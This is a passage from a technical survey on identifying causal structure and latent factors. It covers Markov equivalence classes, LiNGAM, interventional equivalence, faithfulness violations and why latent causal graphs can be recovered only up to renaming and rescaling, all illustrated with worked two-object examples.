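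An earlier theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero assumes that the true factors are independent standard normals and that each has correlation ρ with its own next value. A learned coordinate with variance 1 then has a prediction loss of at least 2(1 − ρ), and only linear functions of the factors reach this minimum. With ρ = 0.9, a true factor has a loss of 0.2. Its square, once standardised, has a correlation of 0.81 with its next value, so its loss is 0.38. The order of the observations in time therefore rules out all nonlinear mixing and leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined.

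Zheng and colleagues remove the rotation by using the set of observed variables that each factor affects. Suppose that z1 affects x1, x2 and x3, and z2 affects only x3. The Jacobian then has four non-zero entries. If we rotate the two factors into each other, both new factors affect all three variables, and the count rises to six. Choosing the rotation with the fewest non-zero entries therefore recovers the factors, up to order and sign. This doesn't work if both factors affect the same variables, because rotation then leaves the count unchanged.

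The theorem requires every pair of footprints to differ. It also requires that effects do not cancel, meaning that for each observed variable, no fixed weighted sum of its derivatives with respect to the factors that affect it is zero everywhere. The two-object example violates the second requirement. Suppose the objects stay in separate halves of the image and cover the same number of pixels, and let U1 and U2 be the independent factors. U1 affects both objects and U2 affects only the second, for a total of three effects. The alternative factors V2 and V1 − 0.6 · V2, each scaled to variance 1, are also independent. V2 affects both objects and the other factor affects only the first, which again gives three effects. The criterion therefore does not determine which object influences the other. This tie arises because U1 and U2 move the second object in the fixed proportion 0.6 to 0.8, and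 a suitably nonlinear causal equation would break it.

Earlier sparsity conditions were stricter about footprints. One common version did not allow any footprint to contain another, which rules out a factor such as lighting that affects the whole image. Zheng and colleagues proved that their footprint condition is strictly weaker than this one and several others. But that comparison leaves out their other assumptions. The Gaussian premise and the time order already narrow the ambiguity to a rotation, so the footprint condition only has to remove that.

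Experiments agreed with the theory. Recovery was nearly perfect when footprints differed, even by a single observed variable. When two factors had identical footprints, the method found the plane containing them but not the individual factors. It also worked well on a version of Shapes3D with Gaussian factors. On a version of dSprites that only partly met the LeJEPA premise, it beat the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, but the premise limited its performance. All the benchmarks were simulated or rendered. The method estimates the footprints from the data, so a user can at least find pairs of learned factors whose footprints look too similar to separate them.

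Knowing how the observations divide into groups can replace most of these assumptions. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, considers blocks of measurements, each an invertible function of its own block of latent variables alone. If f and f̃ are two possible decoders for the same block, f̃⁻¹∘f maps the latent variables of one model to those of the other and involves no other block. If the learner knows which half of the image shows which object, and only the positions vary, each half determines one position up to a change of scale, whatever the correlation between V1 and V2. If each object also varied in colour, this grouping would not let the learner separate its colour from its position.

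### The dispute over the impossibility theorem

The theorem that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible covers arbitrary decoders. The result from Simon and colleagues does not contradict it, because their result covers only a restricted class of decoders that excludes the entangled alternatives. They nonetheless write that it "directly challenges" the accepted view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

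We can check this on the earlier example with two uniform factors. Let the true decoder be the identity, whose columns are orthogonal. The alternative decoder has to undo the bent rotation, and its columns meet at about 132° where the true factors are (0.9, 0.5). An observer who knows that the true decoder has orthogonal columns can therefore reject the alternative. But if the alternative had generated the data, an observer who assumed orthogonal columns would wrongly reject it and accept the identity, which would fit the data perfectly.

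Simon and colleagues could reply that factors without orthogonal effects are not meaningful factors. On that view, the theorem shows which coordinates are unique, but not whether they are the ones a biologist or an engineer wants to find.

The important disagreement, then, is about whether orthogonality holds in natural data. In its favour, Simon and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues, who used it successfully for disentanglement in image generation. But a penalty can be useful without describing the data exactly, and simple images can violate the condition. One example is a blurred spot whose brightness follows a two-dimensional normal curve. If the spot is round, moving it right and moving it up change the pixels in orthogonal directions. If it is elongated and tilted, with a correlation of 0.8 between its horizontal and vertical coordinates, both movements shift the same long edges,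 and the two directions meet at about 143°. Moving the spot along its length and across it would give orthogonal effects. But if the spot can appear anywhere in a rectangular frame, the values of those two coordinates do not fill a box, so neither pair of coordinates meets all the conditions.

Zietlow and colleagues' altered images also suggest that the structure a method relies on can disappear while the factors stay the same. McCormick argues that researchers should state the assumption that singles out one model, say which alternatives remain, and name an observation that would prove the assumption wrong. For orthogonal decoders, one such observation would be that the corners of the data are not right angles, provided the dataset contains enough extreme combinations of factor values to show its corners.

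## Causal graphs over observed variables

When the observer records the causal variables directly, there is no decoder to invert and the variables are already labeled. Only the arrows between them are unknown. This problem is easier than the latent one, but observational data still often fit several graphs equally well. Except where noted, the results below assume that there are no feedback loops and that no unrecorded variable causes two of the recorded ones.

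### What a graph implies about the data

In a structural causal model, each variable depends only on its parents (its direct causes in the graph) and its own independent noise. The joint distribution is therefore a product with one term per variable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

This is the causal Markov factorisation. With three variables and two arrows that meet at V2, it takes three forms:

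- Chain, V1 → V2 → V3: p(v1) · p(v2 | v1) · p(v3 | v2)
- Fork, V1 ← V2 → V3: p(v2) · p(v1 | v2) · p(v3 | v2)
- Collider, V1 → V2 ← V3: p(v1) · p(v3) · p(v2 | v1, v3)

Because p(v1) · p(v2 | v1) = p(v2) · p(v1 | v2), the chain and the fork allow the same distributions. In both, V1 and V3 are independent given V2. In the collider, V1 and V3 are independent, but conditioning on V2 generally makes them dependent.

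All three patterns occur in the family of mice described earlier, where a genetic modification affects the weights of both parents, which in turn affect the weight of the offspring. The modification and the parents' weights form a fork, so the parents' weights are correlated. Among families with the same modification status, the correlation disappears. But if we also select offspring of one weight, a heavier father makes a lighter mother more likely, because the offspring's weight is a collider. Two chains, one through each parent, link the modification to the offspring's weight, so we have to hold both parents' weights fixed to make the modification and the offspring's weight independent.

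The rule for graphs of any size is d-separation. In the definition that Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, use, a set S of variables blocks a path between two others if

- the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

A set of variables S d-separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them in the graph. If the joint distribution factorises according to the graph, d-separated variables are independent given S. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the distribution has no other conditional independences.

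### Markov equivalence

Around 1990, Verma and Pearl found a simple test for whether two DAGs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. *Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs* (2009) states that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have "the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders". Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. A collider a → b ← c is unshielded if a and c are not adjacent.

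No set can d-separate two adjacent variables, because the arrow between them is a path that has no intermediate variable to block. If two variables are not adjacent, the parents of one of them always d-separate them. We can therefore find the adjacent pairs from the independences, since they are the pairs that remain dependent whatever we condition on.

Suppose that b is adjacent to both a and c, but a and c are not adjacent. If b is a collider, no set that separates a from c can contain b. If b is the middle of a chain or fork, every such set must contain it. When a and c are adjacent, no set separates them, so this test can't be used. The converse, that the adjacencies and the colliders with non-adjacent parents determine all the independences, is harder to prove.

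For three named variables there are 25 DAGs, which fall into 11 classes.

| Type of class | Number of classes | DAGs in each | Independences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 1 | All three variables are independent |
| One arrow | 3 | 2 | The third variable is independent of the other two |
| Chain or fork | 3 | 3 | The outer variables are independent given the middle one |
| Collider | 3 | 1 | The two causes are independent, but not given their effect |
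| All pairs adjacent | 1 | 6 | None |

Four of the 25 graphs, the empty one and the three colliders, are the only members of their classes. Independences alone cannot fully determine any of the other 21.

### How large the classes are

Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. The average number of DAGs per class rises from 2.27 for three variables to 3.73 for ten, and appears to level off near 3.75. For ten variables there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes. More than a quarter of the classes contain a single DAG. At the other extreme, if every pair of n variables is adjacent, there are no unshielded colliders and every causal order is possible, so the class contains n! DAGs, or 3,628,800 for ten variables.

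A randomly chosen DAG is more likely to come from a large class, so a user is better served by an average over DAGs than by one over classes. For three variables, the class of a random DAG has 79/25 = 3.16 members on average. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, proved that this average also stays below a fixed bound, however many variables there are.

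These averages give every DAG the same weight, and most DAGs on many variables are dense. Dense graphs tend to have many unshielded colliders, which fix the direction of arrows. Sparse graphs may be more realistic, and their equivalence classes can be very large. For example, suppose a graph on 20 variables consists of ten separate pairs, each joined by one arrow. Reversing any combination of these arrows gives an equivalent graph, so the class has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members.

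Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, used this idea to prove that the classes of sparse random DAGs are very large. An arrow v → w can be reversed by itself exactly when w's parents are v and the parents of v. If k reversible arrows have no variables in common, the class has at least 2ᵏ members. When each variable has a constant number of neighbours on average, k grows almost in proportion to the number of variables. With hidden common causes, even uniformly random graphs have huge classes, and equivalent graphs may differ in which variables are adjacent.

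### The two-object example with visible positions

Suppose that the observer can measure the two positions directly. The true model is still V2 = 0.6 · V1 + 0.8 · U2. The reverse model is

V1 = 0.6 · V2 + 0.8 · U1′

where V2 and U1′ are independent standard normals. Both models give normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6, which fixes the joint distribution completely. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, and here even the coefficients are equal.

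| Quantity | V1 → V2 | V2 → V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean of V2 when V1 happens to be 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean of V2 after setting V1 to 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Mean of V1 after setting V2 to 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Observing that V1 equals 2 is evidence about V2 under either model, but setting V1 to 2 changes V2 only if V1 causes V2. Someone who picks the wrong graph will still make perfect predictions from passive observations, but their predictions about interventions will be wrong.

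### Non-Gaussian noise

The symmetry between the two models is special to linear equations with Gaussian noise. Suppose instead that U1 and U2 are uniform between −√3 and √3, which still gives them variance 1, and keep V1 = U1 and V2 = 0.6 · V1 + 0.8 · U2. If we predict V1 from V2 by linear regression, the error is

V1 − 0.6 · V2 = 0.64 · U1 − 0.48 · U2

This error is uncorrelated with V2 but not independent of it. V2 reaches its maximum of about 2.42 only when U1 and U2 are both √3, where the error must be 0.28. Over all the data, the error ranges from −1.94 to 1.94. In the true direction, the error is 0.8 · U2, which is independent of V1. A test of independence can therefore find the direction of the arrow. Peters and colleagues state more generally that, for two variables, a linear model with a non-zero coefficient has a linear reverse model with independent noise if and only if the cause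 and the noise are both Gaussian.

The version for many variables is LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model of Shimizu and colleagues. If B is the matrix of causal coefficients and e the vector of noise terms, then x = Bx + e, so

e = (I − B)x

Linear ICA can recover the rows of I − B, but not their order or scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the order can be recovered because the graph has no loops. In the example, the rows are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 1). The diagonal of I − B must be all ones, since no variable causes itself. Swapping the rows would put a zero on the diagonal, and no rescaling can turn that into a one. The whole graph can be identified in the same way for any number of variables.

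Peters and Bühlmann proved that a linear model with Gaussian noise is identifiable if all its noise terms have the same variance. For example, if V2 = 0.6 · V1 + U2 and both noise terms have variance 1, the reverse model needs noise variances of 1.36 for V2 and about 0.74 for V1, so the assumption rules it out. But the assumption depends on the units, since measuring V2 in centimetres instead of metres would change its noise variance. Rescaling every variable to variance 1 also removes the variance differences that identify the direction.

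### Nonlinear effects

If the equations can take any form, the direction is again undetermined, because the Darmois construction yields a structural causal model whichever variable it starts from.

An additive-noise model restricts the equations to the form

xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of xⱼ) + noise

For example, let V2 = V1² plus a little independent noise. V1 is close to 2 or −2 when V2 is about 4, but close to 0 when V2 is about 0. The spread of V1 depends on V2, so V1 cannot be a function of V2 plus independent noise.

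Peters and colleagues proved that such models are identifiable unless the function and the two densities satisfy a particular differential equation. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, the only exceptions are linear functions. For a typical choice of function and noise, the distributions of the cause that allow a reverse model all lie in a three-dimensional space, whereas the space of all distributions has infinitely many dimensions. They also showed that any restriction that, in a suitable sense, identifies the causal direction between two variables can identify whole graphs.

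These theorems do not determine which method works best on a finite sample. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compares DirectLiNGAM with FLOP, which finds only a Markov equivalence class, on linear models with 50 variables, non-Gaussian noise and 1,000 observations. On random graphs, FLOP made fewer errors even when all of LiNGAM's assumptions held and FLOP's DAG had to be picked at random from its class. The classes were small, so the random choice added few errors. On chains without colliders, whose classes have 50 members, FLOP found the adjacencies but guessed the directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better. The noise in these tests was fairly close to Gaussian, which makes it harder for LiNGAM to find the directions.

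### Interventions

Experiments can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs without assumptions about the shape of the noise distribution. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) describes a set of experiments by listing the variables each one targets, with an empty list for passive observation. Two DAGs are interventionally Markov equivalent if they can produce the same collections of distributions across these experiments.

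For perfect interventions there is again a simple test, provided that at least one experiment leaves each variable alone. Two DAGs are interventionally equivalent if and only if

- they are Markov equivalent, and
- for every experiment, deleting all arrows into the targets leaves the two graphs with the same adjacencies.

Which graphs an intervention can distinguish depends on the variable it targets. For example, the chain V1 → V2 → V3, the reverse chain and the fork V1 ← V2 → V3 form one Markov equivalence class. An intervention on V2 distinguishes all three, because it leaves only V2 → V3 in the first chain, only V2 → V1 in the reverse chain and both arrows in the fork. An intervention on V1 identifies the first chain but cannot distinguish the reverse chain from the fork.

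Passive data are useful too. If the observer of the two objects intervenes on V1 and sees no effect on V2, there may be an arrow from V2 to V1 or no arrow at all. A correlation in the passive data rules out the second possibility.

Hauser and Bühlmann conjectured that soft interventions would give the same classes. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) proved this in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* for known targets and experiments that include passive observation. Suppose a soft intervention on V2 lowers the coefficient in the two-object example from 0.6 to 0.3. If V2 caused V1, intervening on V2 would not change the slope of V1 on V2. But that slope falls from 0.6 to 0.3/0.73 ≈ 0.41, so the reverse model is wrong.

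Without passive data, one perfect intervention on each variable determines the arrow between V1 and V2, but one soft intervention on each may not. The soft interventions give two different joint distributions with no passive distribution to compare them with, and under either graph, the difference could come from changing V1 in one dataset and V2 in the other.

### How many experiments are enough

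Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments will identify any DAG on N variables. They count passive observation as an experiment and assume that the observer learns the independences in each experiment without error.

An experiment that randomises exactly one of two variables shows whether that variable directly causes the other. If it does not, an arrow may still run the other way. The observer can find out by randomising the other variable instead, or by checking whether the two are adjacent when neither is randomised. An experiment that randomises both provides no information about the arrow between them.

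If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal graph over N variables, for N greater than two. In the worst case, no strategy can succeed with fewer, even one that chooses each experiment based on earlier results. This case occurs when every pair of variables is adjacent and the experimenter happens to start with the final effect and work backwards.

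Randomising many variables at once, independently of one another, takes far fewer experiments than randomising them one at a time. If the N variables are numbered from 0 to N − 1 in binary, experiment k can randomise those whose kth digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one but not the other. This takes about log₂ N experiments, and passive observation shows which pairs are adjacent.

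For eight variables, this takes three experiments plus passive observation, compared with seven single-variable experiments. The passive data are necessary because one variable, numbered 111 in binary, is randomised in every experiment, so the experiments cannot detect arrows into it. When N is not a power of two, a careful choice of targets removes the need for passive data. A thousand variables then require ten experiments instead of 999.

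An intermediate case is an experimenter who can randomise up to k variables at a time, with k less than N/2. Eberhardt and colleagues give the number of experiments as

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂ k

With 64 variables and k = 4, the bound is 31 experiments, compared with 63 for single-variable experiments and seven with no limit on k. These combinatorial bounds don't account for the cost of each experiment or the number of observations it needs.

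### When faithfulness fails

Methods that infer a graph from independences can go wrong if the effects of two paths cancel. Add a third variable to the two-object example:

V3 = 0.5 · V2 − 0.3 · V1 + U3

V1 has a direct effect of −0.3 on V3 and an effect of 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 through V2. Substituting the equation for V2 gives V3 = 0.4 · U2 + U3, which is independent of V1. All three variables are adjacent in the true graph, but their distribution has exactly the independence implied by the collider V1 → V2 ← V3. V2 causes V3, and setting V2 to 2 would raise the mean of V3 from 0 to 1, but anyone who assumes faithfulness will conclude that V3 causes V2.

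*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) gives the usual defence of faithfulness, which is that for Gaussian or discrete variables, the parameters that violate it through exact cancellation have zero volume, so any smooth prior gives them probability zero. But some systems produce cancellations by design. For example, a thermostat turns up the heating in cold weather so that the indoor temperature hardly depends on the outdoor temperature.

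Near-cancellations also cause errors in finite samples. If the direct effect were −0.25 instead of −0.3, and V3 had variance 1, the correlation between V1 and V3 would be 0.05. With 1,000 observations, a standard test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about two times in three. The analyst would then usually infer the same false collider as before.

*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) measures how common this problem is, using a condition stronger than faithfulness. The condition requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value. Among simulated linear Gaussian models with ten variables, about two neighbours per variable and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, nearly all violated the condition for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about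 70% for λ = 0.001. Even with a million observations, sampling error is about 0.001, so collecting more data often won't solve the problem in practice.

Some of these violations reflect weak arrows, which would be hard to detect with any method. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients, the results improved for sparse graphs but hardly changed for dense ones, where many paths can cancel. The percentages also depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients, which real systems need not follow.

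Kugler and colleagues object to treating faithfulness as the default assumption. They compare it with covariance-faithfulness, which requires the zero partial correlations, rather than the conditional independences, to match the graph. Either assumption identifies the Markov equivalence class, and neither implies the other. They describe both as untestable and see no principled reason to prefer faithfulness.

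Some violations can still be detected from the data. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which X1 affects X4 only through X2 and X3, and the effects cancel. X1 and X4 are then independent both unconditionally and given X2 and X3. The widely used PC algorithm stops testing a pair when it finds one independence, and here it wrongly makes X2 and X3 colliders. A conservative version continues testing, finds that the two independences imply different arrows, and marks the directions as ambiguous. No method could do better from this distribution alone, because a graph in which X2 and X3 are colliders could also have produced it.

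Jahn and colleagues extend this approach and prove a bound on the expected share of false discoveries in linear Gaussian models, under a much weaker condition than faithfulness. But they count an error only if the learned graph implies a dependence that the true graph does not. In the example with V3, the true graph implies no independences, so the false collider is not counted as an error even though one of its arrows points the wrong way.

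LiNGAM avoids the problem because it does not assume faithfulness. If U1, U2 and U3 are non-Gaussian, the joint distribution determines all three arrows, even though V1 and V3 are independent.

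## Why graph isomorphism is the limit when the causes are latent

If V1 and V2 are observed and their noise terms are not Gaussian, LiNGAM can find the arrow between them from passive observation. LiNGAM no longer works if the observer sees only x = f(V1, V2), because the unknown decoder f can absorb the causal equations.

### The spurious ICA solution

In the two-object example, V1 = U1 and V2 = 0.6 · U1 + 0.8 · U2. Substituting these into the decoder gives

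x = f(U1, 0.6 · U1 + 0.8 · U2) = g(U1, U2)

so a model with decoder g, independent factors U1 and U2 and no arrows produces exactly the same images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution". Every structural causal model has one. Solving the equations in causal order expresses each variable in terms of the noise, and the decoder can include that calculation.

The same method can add arrows. Any DAG over the latent variables can be given equations that map the noise terms invertibly to new variables V′. A decoder that recovers the noise terms from V′ and then applies g reproduces the original data. With three latent variables, all 25 possible DAGs therefore fit the same observational dataset. If the variables were observed, faithfulness would narrow the 25 to one Markov equivalence class of at most six.

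In a linear model we can see exactly what information is missing. Ren, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry*, discuss the model x = Fz with z = Az + e, where F contains the decoder's weights, A the causal coefficients and e the non-Gaussian noise. Solving for x gives

x = Ke, where K = F(I − A)⁻¹

The data determine K up to the order and scale of its columns. But any A fits the data, as long as F = K(I − A).

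Suppose that the true decoder simply displays the two positions, and the noise is uniform. For any number a, the model

z1 = U1
z2 = a · z1 + 0.8 · U2
x1 = z1
x2 = z2 + (0.6 − a) · z1

gives the same data. Setting a = 0.6 gives the true model and a = 0 the spurious ICA solution, while a = −5 gives a large effect in the wrong direction. An observer who knew that the decoder displays the positions unmixed could conclude that a = 0.6.

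Less knowledge of the decoder is sometimes enough. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite results for linear non-Gaussian models in which each latent variable has at least two "pure" children, which have no other latent cause. In these models, passive data determine both the number of latent variables and the graph. But with an unrestricted nonlinear decoder, the observer cannot recover g and the noise terms, let alone split g into a decoder and causal equations.

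Some interventions do not rule out the spurious solution. Raising the mean of V1 to 2 changes only the distribution of U1, so the model without arrows can represent it as an intervention on its first factor. Likewise, a soft intervention that gives V2 new noise but keeps the coefficient 0.6 changes only the distribution of U2.

A perfect intervention on V2 is different. If V2 = 2 + U2, the second factor of the model without arrows becomes

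(V2 − 0.6 · V1)/0.8 = 2.5 + 1.25 · U2 − 0.75 · U1

which has a correlation of about −0.51 with the first factor. An intervention can remove a variable's causes or change its response to them, but it can't add a cause. Since the second factor had no causes to begin with, no intervention on it alone could produce this correlation.

### The equivalence relation

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define what they hope to recover as a pair (h, G), where h is an encoder and G is the graph over the variables it returns. Two pairs are equivalent if

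h₂ = P ∘ φ ∘ h₁ and G₂ = π(G₁)

Here φ is an elementwise reparametrisation, π is a graph isomorphism from G₁ to G₂, and P reorders the coordinates to match π. The functions in φ and their inverses must be smooth. By convention, causes have lower numbers than their effects, so only permutations that respect this order are allowed. If the graph has no arrows, every permutation is allowed, and the relation is the usual one for nonlinear ICA.

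The earlier model with Z1 = 10 · V2 and Z2 = 2 · V1 satisfies the definition, apart from the numbering convention. The function φ multiplies V1 by 2 and V2 by 10, and the permutation swaps them, so the arrow V1 → V2 becomes Z2 → Z1.

Pairing the same encoder with the arrow Z1 → Z2 would not give an equivalent model, even though any two graphs with one arrow between two variables are isomorphic. The graph alone shows only whether there is an arrow between the two latent variables. We also need the encoder to know which object each learned variable describes, and therefore which object influences the other.

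Two models can have the same graph and coefficients without being equivalent. The mixtures V1′ and V2′ from earlier are connected by an arrow with coefficient 0.6, just as V1 and V2 are, but their encoder blends the two positions. "Up to graph isomorphism" is therefore shorthand for a stricter relation than isomorphism of the graphs.

Brehmer and colleagues' definition explicitly requires the renaming and rescaling to also match the causal equations, the noise distributions, the decoder, the set of interventions and the probability of each intervention. They illustrate this with two models of a row of stones. One records whether each stone is standing, counting from the front, and the other records whether each stone has fallen, counting from the back. Reversing the order and swapping the two values turns one model into the other.

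### Why more interventions do not help

Since perfect interventions rule out the spurious ICA solution, one might hope that enough of them would also determine the names and scales of the variables. Proposition 3.1 of von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that they cannot. For any intervention in one model, every equivalent model has an equally sparse intervention (one that targets the same number of variables) with the same distribution of observations. The proof constructs the second intervention from the first:

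1. Because the models are equivalent, each true variable is a function of one learned variable: Vᵢ = ψᵢ(Z_π(i)).
2. The renaming π carries the parents of Vᵢ to the parents of Z_π(i). The change-of-variables rule therefore gives the conditional density of the learned variable as q(z_π(i) | its parents) = p(ψᵢ(z_π(i)) | the rescaled parents) · |ψᵢ′(z_π(i))|.
3. An intervention replaces p with a new density p̃ for each target. Putting p̃ into the same formula defines a new density q̃ for the corresponding learned variable. All other conditional densities stay as they were.
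4. Each ψᵢ involves a single variable, so the volume factor for the joint density is the product of the factors |ψᵢ′|. The new conditional densities therefore multiply to give exactly the distribution that we would get by renaming and rescaling the intervened V.
5. The learned decoder turns this distribution into the same distribution of observations.

In the example, the perfect intervention V2 = 2 + U2 becomes

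Z1 = 20 + 10 · U2

and the soft intervention V2 = 0.3 · V1 + 0.8 · U2 becomes

Z1 = 1.5 · Z2 + 8 · U2

Each intervention changes one equation in either model, and the perfect intervention is perfect in both. The same construction works for every dataset, so more experiments of this kind do not reduce the ambiguity.

The proposition would be trivial without sparsity, the assumption that few mechanisms change at once. If every mechanism could change from one dataset to the next, any invertible re-encoding of the latent variables, even one that mixes them, could reproduce any collection of datasets. Interventional data therefore exclude models only because the observer assumes sparsity. Equivalent models always need the same number of changes, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one over another.

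The proposition sets a limit on what interventions can achieve, and reaching that limit requires further conditions, such as paired observations or enough datasets from perfect interventions. Restricting the model class can reduce the ambiguity further. For example, von Kügelgen and colleagues list a result by Ahuja and colleagues for polynomial decoders that leaves only linear changes of scale. Compensating for a nonlinear change of scale would generally require a non-polynomial decoder.

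If each dataset comes from an intervention on one variable, the observer can also label the variables by experiment, so that variable 1 is the target of the first experiment. These labels are useful in the laboratory, but the observer cannot tell from them whether variable 1 is a position or a brightness.

### Isomorphism and Markov equivalence

Neither graph isomorphism nor Markov equivalence implies the other. The chain V1 → V2 → V3 and the fork V1 ← V2 → V3 are Markov equivalent because they imply the same conditional independences. They are not isomorphic, because the fork has a variable with two direct effects and the chain does not.

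The colliders V1 → V2 ← V3 and V2 → V1 ← V3 are isomorphic, since swapping the names V1 and V2 turns one into the other. But they are not Markov equivalent, because V1 and V3 are independent in the first graph, whereas V2 and V3 are independent in the second.

The 25 named DAGs on three variables have six shapes.

| Shape | Named DAGs | Markov classes | Renamings that leave the graph unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
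| No arrows | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| One arrow | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Chain | 6 | 3, shared with forks | 1 |
| Fork | 3 | 3, shared with chains | 2 |
| Collider | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All pairs adjacent | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Assuming faithfulness, a researcher who passively observes three visible variables can learn which of the 11 Markov equivalence classes is right, but cannot tell a chain from a fork. With ideal interventional data on three latent variables, the researcher can learn which of the six graph shapes is right, and so can tell a chain from a fork. The researcher can then point to the learned coordinate in the middle, but needs outside information to name it.

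### What survives renaming and rescaling

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* requires that the remaining ambiguity preserve enough structure for causal interpretation. The ambiguity meets this requirement because it preserves the arrows and the conditional independences, which do not depend on scale.

The strength of an arrow also survives if we measure it in a way that does not depend on units. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a definition based on work by Janzing and colleagues:

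C(i → j) = KL(P ‖ P^(i→j))

P is the joint distribution of the latent variables. To get P^(i→j), we cut the arrow from Vᵢ to Vⱼ and feed the equation for Vⱼ an independent copy of Vᵢ instead. The KL divergence between P and P^(i→j) is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Rescaling the latent variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the KL divergence, which measures the arrow's strength, stays the same.

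In the two-object example, feeding V2 an independent copy of V1 leaves both variables standard normal but makes them independent. The strength of the arrow is therefore

C(1 → 2) = −½ · ln(1 − 0.6²) = 0.223 nats

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The coefficient is 0.6 in the original model and 3 in the model with Z1 and Z2, but the influence is 0.223 nats in both. Correlation is not so robust. Replacing V2 with sinh(V2), a smooth and invertible function, lowers its correlation with V1 to about 0.55 without changing the influence.

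Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest comparing these strengths across datasets to find changes in the latent mechanisms. The soft intervention that reduces the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.3 also reduces the influence from 0.223 to about 0.066 nats, and an observer could measure this drop without knowing the units.

With only two variables, influence equals mutual information, a standard measure of dependence, but in larger graphs the two can differ. Recall the third variable whose dependence on V1 cancelled out:

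V3 = 0.5 · V2 − 0.3 · V1 + U3

The mutual information between V1 and V3 is zero. But if U3 is a standard normal, V3 has variance 1 given both V1 and V2. Feeding the equation an independent copy of V1 raises this variance to 1.09, so the influence of the direct arrow is

C(1 → 3) = ½ · ln(1.09) ≈ 0.043 nats

The observer cannot recover the variables' names or units, or the size or sign of a coefficient. Replacing V1 with −V1 changes the coefficient 0.6 to −0.6, so the observer cannot tell whether moving the first object to the right moves the second to the right or to the left. Some comparisons of signs can still be recovered. The three arrows in the cancellation example have coefficients 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3. Reversing any one variable flips the signs of two coefficients, so the product of all three stays negative. The direct and indirect effects of V1 on V3 therefore have opposite signs in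 every equivalent model.

The form of the equations can change too. After the sinh transformation, the equation for the second variable is no longer linear and its noise is no longer additive. So when the decoder is unrestricted, this kind of data can't establish that the latent causal effects are linear.

The observer also cannot predict the result of moving an object by 2 centimetres, but they can predict the result of an intervention defined by an example, such as placing the second object where it is in a particular image. The encoder gives a value of Z1 for that image, and setting Z1 to this value has the same effect as setting V2 to the object's position in the image.

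### Variables in symmetric positions

Two variables are structurally interchangeable when some renaming swaps them and preserves every arrow, as with V1 and V2 in the collider V1 → V3 ← V2. If k of the six renamings leave a shape unchanged, it has 6/k named versions, which gives the counts in the table.

Two variables can have the same number of causes and effects and still be distinguishable by their positions in the graph. In the chain V1 → V2 → V3 → V4, both V2 and V3 have one direct cause and one direct effect, but only V3's direct cause has a cause of its own. Every variable in a chain has a unique position, so an observer who recovers the graph can match each learned variable to its place.

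Even interchangeable variables may differ in other ways. Suppose

V3 = 0.8 · V1 + 0.3 · V2 + U3

where V1, V2 and U3 are independent standard normals. The influence of V1 on V3 is ½ · ln(1.64), or about 0.247 nats, while that of V2 is about 0.043 nats. The observer can distinguish them as the stronger and the weaker cause. If both coefficients were 0.8, the latent causal model itself would be symmetric. Each learned variable would still correspond to one true cause, and the observer could tell them apart by looking at the images, but nothing in the latent model would say which to call V1.

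### What makes a variable causal

So far we have taken V1 and V2 to be the true causal variables, and other coordinates, such as U1 and U2, to be spurious. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, asks what happens when we describe the same system with different variables. The example is a pair of particles that stay where they are, whose positions P1 and P2 are independent standard normals. An equivalent description uses

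C = 2 · P1 + P2
D = P1 + 2 · P2

Suppose P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, so C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an intervention on one variable in the first description is an intervention on two in the second. The reverse also holds, since lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 moves the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but neither causes the other. They have no hidden common cause either, because P1 and P2 describe the same state in other terms and do not cause it. This appears to violate the assumption that causally unconnected variables are independent.

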